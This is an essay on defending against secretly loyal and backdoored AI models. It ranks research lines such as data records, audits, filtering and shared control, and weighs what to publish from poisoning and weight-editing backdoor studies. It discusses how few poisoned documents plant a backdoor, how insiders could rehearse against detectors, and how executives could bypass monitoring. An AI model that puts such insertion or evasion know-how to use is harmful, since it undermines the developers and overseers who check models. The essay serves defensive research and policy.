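Every model organism project or feasibility study starts with an attempt to install a loyalty, so it produces knowledge about how to insert one. Work on monitoring systems produces some too. For instance, Bowers and colleagues needed only 32 poisoned examples to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, according to Forethought's summary of the agenda. Defenders can respond by getting the monitor from a different supplier than the model, but an inserter learns how few poisoned examples are enough. Benchmarks and detection methods mostly reveal which audits an inserter should worry about.

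The summary doesn't rank the five directions. A funder who split its money equally among them would put 40 percent into model organisms and feasibility studies. Some of that is unavoidable, because nobody can benchmark a defense against broad loyalties until someone has built a broadly loyal model. But researchers have already built narrowly loyal models, so a funder could first pay for benchmarks, monitor tests and removal experiments on those, and commission a broader model once a specific defense is ready to test on it.

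### Davidson's three levels of security

In his paper for Forethought, Davidson describes three levels of security a developer might have and suggests how to divide additional research effort among them.

| Scenario | Developer prevents swapping of deployed models | Developer audits finished models | Developer records all training data | Share of additional effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 40% |
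| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No | About 55% |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No | About 5% |

He published this as a rough research note and qualified the percentages with "maybe". In January 2026 he suspected that the leading developers were still at Plan C.

Davidson would give Plan B the most research effort, although Plan A is safer and, in his forecast, more likely. He reasons that defenders are strong under Plan A, which leaves less risk for research to remove. The risk is much higher under Plan B, so better techniques could achieve more. The work is also more urgent, because companies are most likely to be at Plan B if superhuman AI arrives soon, and then researchers can't put it off. Plan C is the most dangerous because swapping a model could be much easier than poisoning one, but machine learning can't prevent swapping.

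A simple model shows how much the split depends on forecasts. Let *p* be the chance of a scenario and *s* the amount of risk that each doubling of research effort would remove in it. The best division then gives each scenario a share proportional to

*p* × *s*.

Suppose Plan A has a 60 percent chance and Plan B a 30 percent chance (both numbers are invented). Davidson's split of 40 percent of effort for Plan A and 55 percent for Plan B then implies that doubling effort removes 2.75 times as much risk under Plan B as under Plan A. If the chance of Plan A rose to 75 percent and that of Plan B fell to 15 percent, the same ratio would give Plan A about 61 percent of effort and Plan B about 34 percent. Someone who expects companies to be slow to record their data, or superhuman AI to come early, should favor Plan B.

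Davidson's reasoning for favoring Plan B over Plan C is less settled. He gives Plan C almost nothing because researchers can't improve defensive techniques there, and he considers such improvement the main benefit of working early. Yet he also expects Plan B to prove insufficient in the end, and wants research on it to put more weight on forecasting the danger. The case for Plan B therefore depends on experiments that can serve both purposes, providing evidence of the risk if the blue team loses and a method defenders can use if it wins.

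Plan B research also teaches more about how to insert backdoors and hidden objectives, because Davidson wants its red teams to attempt secret loyalties. Under Plan A, he would begin with a password that only switches off a model's safety rules. In a footnote to the Forethought paper, he recommends giving the red team a harmless goal. The team wins if its model passes the audit and later outputs a fixed sentence. As with the loyalty to the invented Ostrel, the method used to create this harmless model might still be harmful.

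Davidson's percentages cover only machine-learning experiments, so his 40 percent for recording data is a share of those experiments, not of all resources. He thinks adopting Plan A is the most effective remedy, but most of that work is security engineering, which the percentages don't include. In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he also urged security teams to give more priority to stopping unauthorized edits to a model.

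### What Banerjee and Aarne want from government

Banerjee and Aarne sort defenses into infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and control of models in use. They consider all four underdeveloped and want investment in all of them at once, because no single one gives complete protection. That is little help to a funder who can afford only one. Their four policy recommendations are more specific:

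- Government should organize attacks on developers as exercises. Intelligence teams would try to break into the infrastructure, while private security firms would try to poison models on separate test systems. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts.
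- The National Institute of Standards and Technology should write voluntary standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten experienced attackers with up to $1 million, the middle one against about 100 people with up to $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people with close to $1 billion and several years.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a center where developers and security agencies warn each other of attacks. Companies would need explicit protection from antitrust law to share details of data poisoning.
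- Government research agencies such as DARPA and IARPA should start three programs, on detecting tampered models, securing infrastructure and controlling models in use. The detection program would build on TrojAI and set blue teams against red teams.

The exercises have a precedent in Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked US military networks using only publicly available tools. The team found the defenses inadequate, and Banerjee and Aarne credit its findings with leading to what became US Cyber Command.

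These recommendations protect less well against a company's own leaders than against other attackers. The lowest level of the proposed standards already covers disgruntled employees, but the levels classify attackers by budget and team size, and a chief executive needs neither a large budget nor a team to gain access. The pilot exercises also depend on company leaders agreeing to take part.

### Comparing the lines of research

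The table below compares all the lines of research by the same criteria, which none of the three proposals does. The criteria are the five questions about access, adaptation, timing, adoption and independence, plus how neglected each line is and how early the work has to start.

Neglectedness is difficult to estimate. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. Chaver works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving but was giving a personal view, based on a self-described "relatively shallow" investigation. Chaver counted 30 to 50 people working on a group of topics that includes data filtering, provenance and sabotage during development, and 20 to 30 on verifying what data centers compute. By comparison, 150 to 200 people work on securing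 critical infrastructure. If the 30 to 50 people in the filtering and provenance group also spend a third to half of their time on it, they are equivalent to only 10 to 25 full-time workers.

In the table, M marks an entry based on a measurement, A marks one based on argument or a rough estimate, and U marks one that is unknown.

| Research line | Who can use it | Does it work once known? | Who moves last? | Adoption | Does it work against leaders? | Neglectedness | When work must start |
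|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data records | Developers (A) | Yes (A) | Defenders who keep the data (A) | Slow (A) | With outside checks (A) | 30–50 people, including filtering (A) | Before collecting data (A) |
| Data filtering | Developers (A) | Not against some poison (M) | Defenders, against outsiders (A) | Limited by false alarms (M) | No (A) | 30–50 people, including records (A) | Later, if the data is kept (A) |
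| Shared control and training checks | Developers and outside verifiers (A) | Yes, in small tests (M) | Defenders, with random checks (A) | Overhead known for small models (M) | With an outside key holder (A) | 20–30 people on data-center checks (A) | Before training (A) |
| Audits of finished models | Best tools need more than chat (M) | Evasion weakened one backdoor (M) | Insiders before release, defenders after (A) | Fast for developers (A) | If outsiders have access (A) | Few people (A) | Before release (A) |
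| Removal | Anyone with the weights (A) | Unknown (U) | Insiders, if they can rehearse (A) | Unknown (U) | No, leaders can skip it (A) | Unknown (U) | Before release (A) |
| Insertion research | Defenders and skilled insiders (A) | Depends on the defense tested (A) | Defenders, if they adapt first (A) | Inserters may be faster (A) | Outsiders can use open models (M) | Unknown (U) | Before anyone relies on a defense (A) |

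Only seven of the 42 entries rest on measurements, some from small models or a single test, so the entries support only a rough, tentative ranking. Data records and shared control come first, because they still work when inserters know about them and a company can't create the records afterward. Tests of audits against informed inserters come second, because developers already use audits but have little evidence of how well they work in that case. Removal and filtering come third, and research into new insertion methods comes last unless it tests a particular defense.

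One argument for ranking insertion research higher is that a procedure for installing a loyalty might leave a recognizable mark on the model, as the essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests. Defenders who ran the procedure themselves could then learn to spot the mark in other models. An inserter also needs some way to confirm that the installation worked, and defenders might find and use the same check. The essay presents this as possible but doesn't claim it is likely. A modest experiment could test it with the narrow loyalties that researchers can already install, so nobody would need to invent a stealthier method.

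### How the order changes with the inserter

The rough order fits an employee best. An outsider or a chief executive calls for different priorities.

| Priority | Outsider | Employee | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Filtering, with all data kept for later checks | Shared control and data records | Outside checks on training and released weights |
| Second | Removal, and audits that search for triggers | Audits the employee can't rehearse | Audits that outsiders run |
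| Third | Records that trace poison to its source | Filtering of fine-tuning data | Records deposited outside the company |
| Last | Two-person approval | Removal the employee can rehearse | Filters and removal that the company runs |

Employees can often test an attack against a company's filters and backdoor removal methods, which outsiders can't easily do, but unlike outsiders they need someone else's approval. A state with recruits inside the company resembles a well-funded employee, except that it may also have recruited the person who gives that approval.

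The essay on secretly loyal AIs predicts that attackers will have automated AI researchers do the technical work. If so, defenders could monitor requests to those systems, because the requests have to be in something close to natural language. Monitoring seems promising against employees but is much weaker against senior executives, who, according to the essay, can bypass it and use models without safety training. The essay describes senior executives and states as the most worrying attackers.

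Outside checks come first in the last column because an executive can control the company's own defenses. In the AXRP interview, Davidson proposed that companies send a copy of their weights to a secure place they don't control, so that an executive couldn't delete the evidence before better tests exist. Buyers can also have models from several companies check each other's work, since one inserter is unlikely to have compromised them all. But this fails if one company gets far ahead of the rest, which the essay considers more likely than not.

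Outside auditors can also start with a manageable list. The essay counts about 25 high-priority principals, including leaders of AI companies and senior officials of rival and allied governments. Including every insider with access to training infrastructure would add 500 to 2,000 more. At 90 answers per principal, as in the earlier audit example, the short list takes 2,250 answers, while 2,000 insiders would take 180,000. Research on tests for leaders and governments can therefore start now, but shared control is a better safeguard against the many insiders.

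Chaver notes that more security could increase other risks, including concentration of power. A company that locks out spies and junior staff but not its chief executive might leave that person with sole control of the model. Funding for internal security should therefore come with funding for outside verification.

The ranking can depend on how much harm a funder expects from each group that might insert a backdoor or hidden objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filtering cuts the harm from outsiders by 50 percent and from employees by 20 percent, but doesn't reduce the harm from executives. Shared control with outside verification cuts the harm from outsiders by 10 percent, from employees by 50 and from executives by 20. If outsiders account for 10 percent of expected harm, employees for 30 and executives for 60, filtering removes 11 percent of the total and shared control removes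 28. If outsiders account for 60 percent and executives for 10, filtering removes 36 percent and shared control 23. With employees fixed at 30 percent, filtering removes more only if outsiders account for more than about 38 percent of the harm. A funder who shares the essay's concern about executives and states should fund shared control first.

### Who can change the division

Funders have already shaped this small field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, funded the work in which Lamerton and Roger built their loyal models. Coefficient Giving offers grants to people who want to move into AI security, and it invites applications for new organizations and larger projects through its request for proposals on AI governance. It is also interested in funding AI risk training for security engineers.

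An agenda can redirect researchers without a large budget. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* came out of an event where participants chose among five research tracks based on Kwon and colleagues' directions. MATS's page *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* describes a research stream on secret loyalties, with some projects that build model organisms and others that stress-test detection and mitigation. The model-organism projects include studying how someone could install a loyalty without human overseers noticing. According to *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, that new organization is hiring machine-learning researchers for its own agenda and may release auditing tools as software for others. Much of this work depends on model organisms, so a funder who wants to favor defense could fund the stress tests and the tools, and fund new organisms only when the applicant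 names a defense to test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which invites work on AI systems that covertly poison other AI systems. AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming* covers both the feasibility of installing backdoors or secret loyalties and the countermeasures. That agenda lists research problems but no funding amounts. In the United States, the three programs that Banerjee and Aarne want are only proposals. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for investment in control systems and for a center to share threat information. Banerjee and Aarne object that the center would serve critical infrastructure that uses AI but not the companies that develop it.

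A program's total budget would be a poor guide to whether the program helps defenders or attackers, because a grant for research on secret loyalties can pay for a detector or for a way to evade one. Funders could show the division by reporting how much they spend on each of records, training checks, audits, removal and insertion. They could also publish how many grants led a developer to change its practice.

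Developers have the most direct influence, because they control the training data and employ the security engineers. According to the Forethought summary of their agenda, Kwon and colleagues ask developers to test for loyalty to particular principals and to trust nobody, including executives, with training systems by default. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that companies lend researchers to government programs for 6 to 12 months and contribute proprietary data and model access. This would especially help Plan A research, because outsiders can't easily study a data-recording system they have never seen. But a developer that supplies all the access can also steer researchers away from methods that would constrain its leaders.

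Hosts of shared benchmarks influence the work of people they don't pay. TrojAI included few language models, for example, so teams that entered its competitions mostly practiced on other systems. A host that wanted to favor defense could give separate scores for what a customer, an outside auditor and a developer can find. It could also penalize teams for flagging clean models as backdoored because, as Davidson points out, most training runs will not be poisoned.

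### Can machine-learning researchers do security work?

One objection to ranking records and shared control first is that most people in this field train and test models, and can't simply become security engineers. In Chaver's account, which supports this objection, the scarcest people are mid-career security engineers from leading AI companies, large cloud providers or national security, followed by people with deep experience of the hardware and software that machine learning runs on. Someone who studies model organisms may have neither background. If ten such researchers switched fields and took two years to become useful, research on audits would lose 20 person-years of work before security gained anything.

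One reply is that funders can redirect money even if researchers don't change fields. A funder can hire an experienced security engineer and teach them about AI, which may be quicker than teaching security to a machine-learning researcher. The field has only 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, so ten more would enlarge it by 17 to 25 percent. This hiring is limited by the supply of such engineers, whom AI companies and cloud providers also want to hire.

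Another reply is that many of the open problems in prevention are machine-learning problems. Researchers need machine learning to trace a behavior to the data that caused it, to check whether a model was trained on the data its developer declared, and to show the person approving a dataset how it would affect a model. Banerjee and Aarne write that known engineering practice is enough to defend against ordinary attackers, but that defending against the most capable states involves unsolved research problems. In the exercises they propose, one team attacks the infrastructure and another attacks the model, so nobody needs both security and machine-learning skills.

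Policy researchers can contribute without building anything. Chaver cites RAND's report on securing model weights, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took up in their safety policies. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering, so producing one would be a natural next project. Someone still has to turn such a report into a working system, and Chaver finds few organizations outside the AI companies that do this. A funder could start such an organization with a small team of security engineers and a few machine-learning researchers, and have it build a data-recording system that a developer could adopt without slowing its training much.

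## What should be published, and what should be shared only with some?

A team that builds a data-recording system can publish nearly all of its work, because the system still protects data even when inserters know its design. The decision is harder for a team that builds secretly loyal models, but it can release only part of its work, since different parts of a paper help different people.

### Six things a team could release

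Suppose a team trains ten small models to favor Ostrel, the invented supplier, and shows that a widely used audit misses eight of them. The team then builds a detector that does better. It now has:

- the finding, which is that the audit missed eight models out of ten;
- the method, meaning how the team trained the models;
- the code and training data;
- the ten altered models;
- the detector;
- private test cases, which are further models, some loyal and some clean, that the team holds back for scoring detectors.

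The team can release each of these publicly, delay its release until defenders have a fix, share it only with people the team has vetted, or withhold it.

| Part | Full release | Delay until a fix exists | Vetted access | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Warns every defender, but may prompt attempts | Helps if someone can act in the meantime | Hard to confine to a few people | Leaves defenders relying on a weak audit |
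| Method | Allows full replication, but helps skilled insiders | Gives defenders a head start | Lets a second team replicate the work | Nobody can test how general the result is |
| Code and data | Saves defenders time, but helps less skilled inserters | Adds little if the method is already public | Enough for most replication | Protects little if the method is simple |
| Altered models | Anyone can test a detector on them, but nobody can recall the copies | Lets developers prepare first | Auditors can test on the team's machines | Detector builders have nothing to test on |
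| Detector | Anyone can run and check it, but inserters can rehearse against it | Lets defenders scan existing models first | Allows some outside checking | Nobody outside can check it |
| Private test cases | Ends their use as a hidden test | Safe once the team has retired them | An independent tester can run them | Keeps the test fair, if the team is honest |

A team can't take back what it has released, which is a reason to share work with a small group first when the risk is unclear, and to set a date for reconsidering wider release. A team that is waiting for a fix also needs to set a date, because a fix may never be found.

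A team that wants to protect its method also has to be careful about sharing its models and detector. Someone who has both an altered model and the original can compare them and perhaps work out some of the method. A detailed description of the detector reveals which traces the method leaves.

Vetting is awkward in this field because engineers at AI companies, the obvious people to trust with a method, also have the access to misuse it. Independent auditors are safer recipients, provided they can't alter any model that people use. A study's finding is usually the easiest part to publish. For example, a hospital that learns that an audit misses most secretly loyal models can stop relying on that audit without knowing how the models were trained.

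### Publishing the study without the recipe

A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of the secret-loyalty agenda called the work "very dual use", meaning that it could help attackers as well as defenders. One of the agenda's authors, speaking only for themselves, agreed. The author thought that researchers arguably need good prototypes of secretly loyal models, but that explaining how to make them would be bad. One option was for researchers to build the models and publish what they learned from studying them, without describing how they made them. The author wanted defenses to be mature before real attacks arrive, and knew of no better way to develop them than testing them on artificial cases.

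Withholding a method hinders the replication of some claims more than others. If a team reports that an audit missed eight of its ten models, other researchers need only the models to check this. They need the method to check a claim about how much data it takes to train a loyalty into a model, or a claim that loyalties generally survive further training.

The attempt to replicate Anthropic's sleeper agents found that a backdoor's persistence depends on how it was installed. The researchers could not have learned this from a set of finished models. As with TrojAI's models, a detector that catches all ten Ostrel models might also have learned only one team's training habits. If so, ten successes are not much better evidence than one.

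A second team could receive the method under the same security rules, try to reproduce the models, and publish whether it succeeded. The funder should choose that team, because the original researchers might pick people who share their assumptions. The original team could also deposit a hash of its full write-up on the day it publishes, so it can later prove the write-up hasn't changed. These checks are still weaker than full publication, which lets anyone look for mistakes.

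Withholding a method protects little when it is already public. For example, a reply in the same discussion points another reader to Lamerton and Roger's account of installing a narrow loyalty. Withholding makes more sense for broad loyalties, for which nobody has published a reliable method.

### Why the 250-document result came out

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tested. They published the finding and the method but held back the code and data.

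Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explained the decision to publish in an accompanying article. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. A warning therefore helps defenders, who still have time to respond. Anthropic also argued that attackers learn less from the result than defenders do, because attackers' main difficulty was getting any text into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer.

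Souly and colleagues make the same argument about timing in their ethics statement. They add that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, since they never tested whether the backdoor survives realistic training after pretraining. The attacks they used were already in the literature, and earlier researchers had argued that poisoning was practical.

The timing argument holds for outside attackers but is weaker for employees, who can practice against a filter beforehand. It also depends on defenders being able to recognize poisoned data when they inspect it, which Draganov and colleagues' results put in doubt.

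The claim that attackers gain little is harder to accept. The same article says that needing so few documents makes the weakness "far more accessible to potential attackers". The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, this would take about 155,000 documents of average length. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13 percent of planted texts reach the training set, so the attacker would need to plant about 119 million pages. The new result cuts that to about 190,000. An attacker with a page guaranteed to enter the training set could get the same saving by writing more text on it, but someone adding text to other people's websites has less room to do so.

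Holding back the code probably made little difference, because the method is simple and both the article and the paper explain it. The decision to publish the finding mattered more, and it seems right, both because developers might otherwise have believed that larger models were safer and because the demonstrated backdoor only produced gibberish. Banerjee and Aarne later used the 250-document figure in defensive work to calculate how accurate a filter must be, but this doesn't show that any developer improved its filters.

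### Microsoft's disclosure of November 2026

Microsoft published something closer to a usable attack. *Lazarus, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who can alter a model's weights can give an AI agent a backdoor without retraining it. An agent is a model that can run commands and use other software, so a triggered backdoor can make it run the attacker's command with whatever permissions its user has granted. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the backdoor worked in at least 98.8 percent of tests with the trigger and did not activate in any test without it. In a model with 27 billion parameters, it worked in 51 to 84 percent of tests with the trigger.

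Banerjee and Aarne had ranked direct tampering with weights below data poisoning, partly because they expected developers to notice crude edits. But the edited 27-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the original on standard tests, which gives defenders a reason to change their priorities.

The team discovered the attack in February 2026 and told security teams at Microsoft and other organizations. It then spent months testing the attack on more models and developing defenses. In November it released a paper that explains the method and links to a code repository. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

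Zeng and colleagues advise the public sites that distribute models, and the companies that sell them, to:

- have AI agents examine the weights of every model;
- compare each model with the one it claims to derive from;
- test agent software with backdoored models;
- show where a model came from and whether anyone has audited it, before people can download it;
- warn that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behavior.

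They tell users to prefer official releases they can trace, keep passwords and sensitive files away from agents, log what agents do, and approve important actions themselves. Help Net Security adds that Microsoft recommends running an agent's code in isolation and restricting its outgoing network traffic.

Almost none of this advice depends on knowing how the backdoor works. A company that knows only that a small edit can be dangerous can still restrict its agents' permissions or compare a model with its original. People building detectors that work without an original for comparison need the method most. Microsoft could have published the finding and the advice in November and given the method to those people first. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a report in Russian, the company was also still developing defenses for Foundry, its platform for AI models,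 including automatic weight analysis and signatures that confirm a model's integrity.

Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected to the advice to use AI agents as auditors. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he complained that Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs.

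In the paper, a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4 percent of the altered test models and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of clean ones, without using the original models for comparison. These are laboratory results, and the false-alarm rate would be a problem in practice. If a site hosted 10,000 models and ten had been altered, the detector would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 969 clean models, so fewer than one in 100 flagged models would be altered. Comparing the flagged models with their originals, if available, would clear many of the false alarms. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires that comparison.

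Kirkwood also objects that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who has designed around it. The 91.4 percent figure comes from models that the team altered itself, so it isn't evidence against this objection. Someone who has read the paper knows both the attack and the general approach to detecting it.

### What secrecy is worth when an AI can rediscover the attack

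Zeng and colleagues write that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "autonomously" discovered the core weakness using Opus 4.5. According to ITPro, Microsoft's article says the agent found "most of this threat" by itself. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* adds that Papailiopoulos had asked the agent to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. So a person chose the question, and people spent months turning the answer into a tested attack. The account of the agent's role comes from the researchers themselves.

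Even with those qualifications, the claim makes withholding less useful. Secrecy helps only until an inserter finds the same weakness independently, and anyone could pay to use the agent that found this one. If inserters had, to invent a figure, a 2 percent chance of rediscovering a weakness each month, there would be an 83 percent chance that they still hadn't found it after nine months, roughly the time between discovery and publication here. If AI agents raised the monthly chance to 15 percent, that would fall to 23 percent. ITPro also reports that researchers from Anthropic and MIT had seen similar results, which suggests that this weakness was not especially hard to find.

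Capable agents also make it harder to publish a finding while keeping its method secret. An inserter who reads that a small edit can create a reliable backdoor knows what to look for and that the search can succeed. Withholding the method might have delayed a skilled reader by months in 2020, but it may delay someone with a good research agent by only days or weeks. Nobody has measured this, but a vetted team could do so by giving an agent only the published summary of a withheld method and recording how long it takes to reproduce the result.

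The same agents can help defenders. Zeng and colleagues found that advanced agents could detect the kind of tampering that one such agent had discovered, and they want organizations to use agents routinely to look for new threats. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to check every model and investigate the false alarms. A short delay in publishing therefore helps most when defenders have specific work to finish in that time, such as scanning the models already on a public site. It helps much less if they are only hoping that nobody else will make the discovery.

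An AI company could make unpublished methods harder to rediscover by having its models refuse requests for help with this, or by logging those requests. Neither measure would restrain the company's own executives, or people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

### Should detectors be secret?

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters confidential so that people trying to insert backdoors or hidden objectives can't practice evading them. The same argument for secrecy applies to audits of finished models.

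The case for publishing detectors is that outsiders can't find out whether a secret one works. Microsoft published its research on detecting backdoors in February 2026, which let Haselhorst and colleagues test the research's assumption about memorized data. They found only weak support for it. If Microsoft had kept the research private, customers might have gone on trusting its scanner in cases where it fails.

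Secrecy also favors insiders, who can still practice against the detector. An executive can announce that a confidential test found nothing, and a regulator without access to the test cannot dispute this.

Invented numbers show how much the answer depends on who the inserters are. Suppose a published detector catches 40 percent of compromised models once everyone has adapted to it. A secret one catches 60 percent of those from outsiders but only 20 percent of those from insiders who have studied it. If insiders account for a share *q* of the compromised models, the secret detector catches

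0.60(1 − *q*) + 0.20*q* = 0.60 − 0.40*q*.

This is better than the published detector only if *q* is below one half. If the two groups cause different amounts of damage, *q* should be the insiders' share of expected harm instead. Secrecy therefore suits filters for public web text, where outsiders are the main concern, better than it suits audits meant to catch a company's own staff.

Cryptographers publish how a cipher works and keep only the key secret. Developers of a detector could likewise publish its design and keep the test questions, the random choices and some of the test models private. Outsiders could then look for faults in the design, but someone inserting a backdoor still couldn't rehearse the exact test. TrojAI came close to this by keeping test models hidden.

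The secret part must be easy to replace, because every result reveals something about it. Ten pass-or-fail answers can in principle distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so the tester should limit how often anyone can submit a model and log each attempt. Someone outside the developer also has to hold the secret part, because otherwise the people with the most power over the model can still practice on the test in advance.

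### What software disclosure can teach

Software researchers have debated disclosure for decades and have measured some of its effects. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used records from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Those attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure.

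Secrecy didn't protect the victims of those 18 flaws, since some attackers already knew about the flaws. But publication brought in many more attackers, so its net effect depended on how fast vendors wrote patches and users installed them. The study also provides little evidence about flaws that no attacker had found, where secrecy may have worked well.

Publication does more good when a fix can follow. Microsoft's security blog reports that its researchers filed 59 bug reports on the Linux kernel, which led to 38 merged fixes by November 2026. Each fix removes the bug for everyone who installs the update. No comparable update would stop people from editing a model's weights. A developer can replace a compromised model if it has a clean copy, but the next model will be just as easy to edit. The lasting remedy is to control who can change the weights and to check them before use, but thousands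 of organizations would each have to do this separately.

Deciding whom to warn is also harder. A software flaw usually has an identifiable vendor, whereas a method that works on many models concerns every developer, every site that distributes models and every company that runs one. Warning only a small group makes a leak less likely but leaves most defenders unprepared. If each organization had a 1 percent chance per month of leaking the method (another invented figure), the chance of at least one leak in six months would be 26 percent with five organizations and 95 percent with 50.

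The comparison works better when someone finds a backdoor in one particular model. The researcher can notify the developer, allow time to replace the model, and then publish. If the researcher suspects a secret loyalty, though, the developer may be the wrong first contact, because its leaders may have installed the loyalty and could destroy the evidence if warned. The researcher should then store a copy of the evidence where the company can't reach it and go to a regulator or another outside body.

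### What conferences and funders can require

Conferences revise their rules every year, and the ones described here applied to 2025 meetings. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expected researchers to protect the users of vulnerable systems, and considered notice of 45 to 90 days before publication consistent with that duty. USENIX Security, another leading security conference, required every paper to discuss ethics and expected authors to share their code and data by default or explain why they couldn't. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, used its checklist to ask authors to describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse.

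These rules suit ordinary software flaws better than research on hidden objectives. Ninety days may be enough to write a patch, but it is a short time to build a system that records training data. A rule that favors sharing code and data helps detection research but could spread insertion methods unless reviewers accept safety as a reason to withhold them. Reviewers see a paper only after the work is finished, often after the authors have posted it online. Companies can avoid review by publishing on their own websites.

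Funders can set conditions before anyone builds a model. They could require a release plan listing who will get each part of the work and when, and naming someone outside the team to approve exceptions. They could pay a second team to replicate any result whose method stays private. For detectors, they could require the figures Kirkwood wanted and a test against an inserter who knows the detector's design.

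Large programs need such conditions most. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot that would, among other things, test leading AI companies' data curation by attacking it. The results would show how well the industry resists poisoning and which weaknesses each company has. The program could safely publish the overall success rates and the types of defense that failed, and give each company the details of its own weaknesses. The funder should keep a copy of those details and set a date for retesting, so that a company's leaders can't bury the results.
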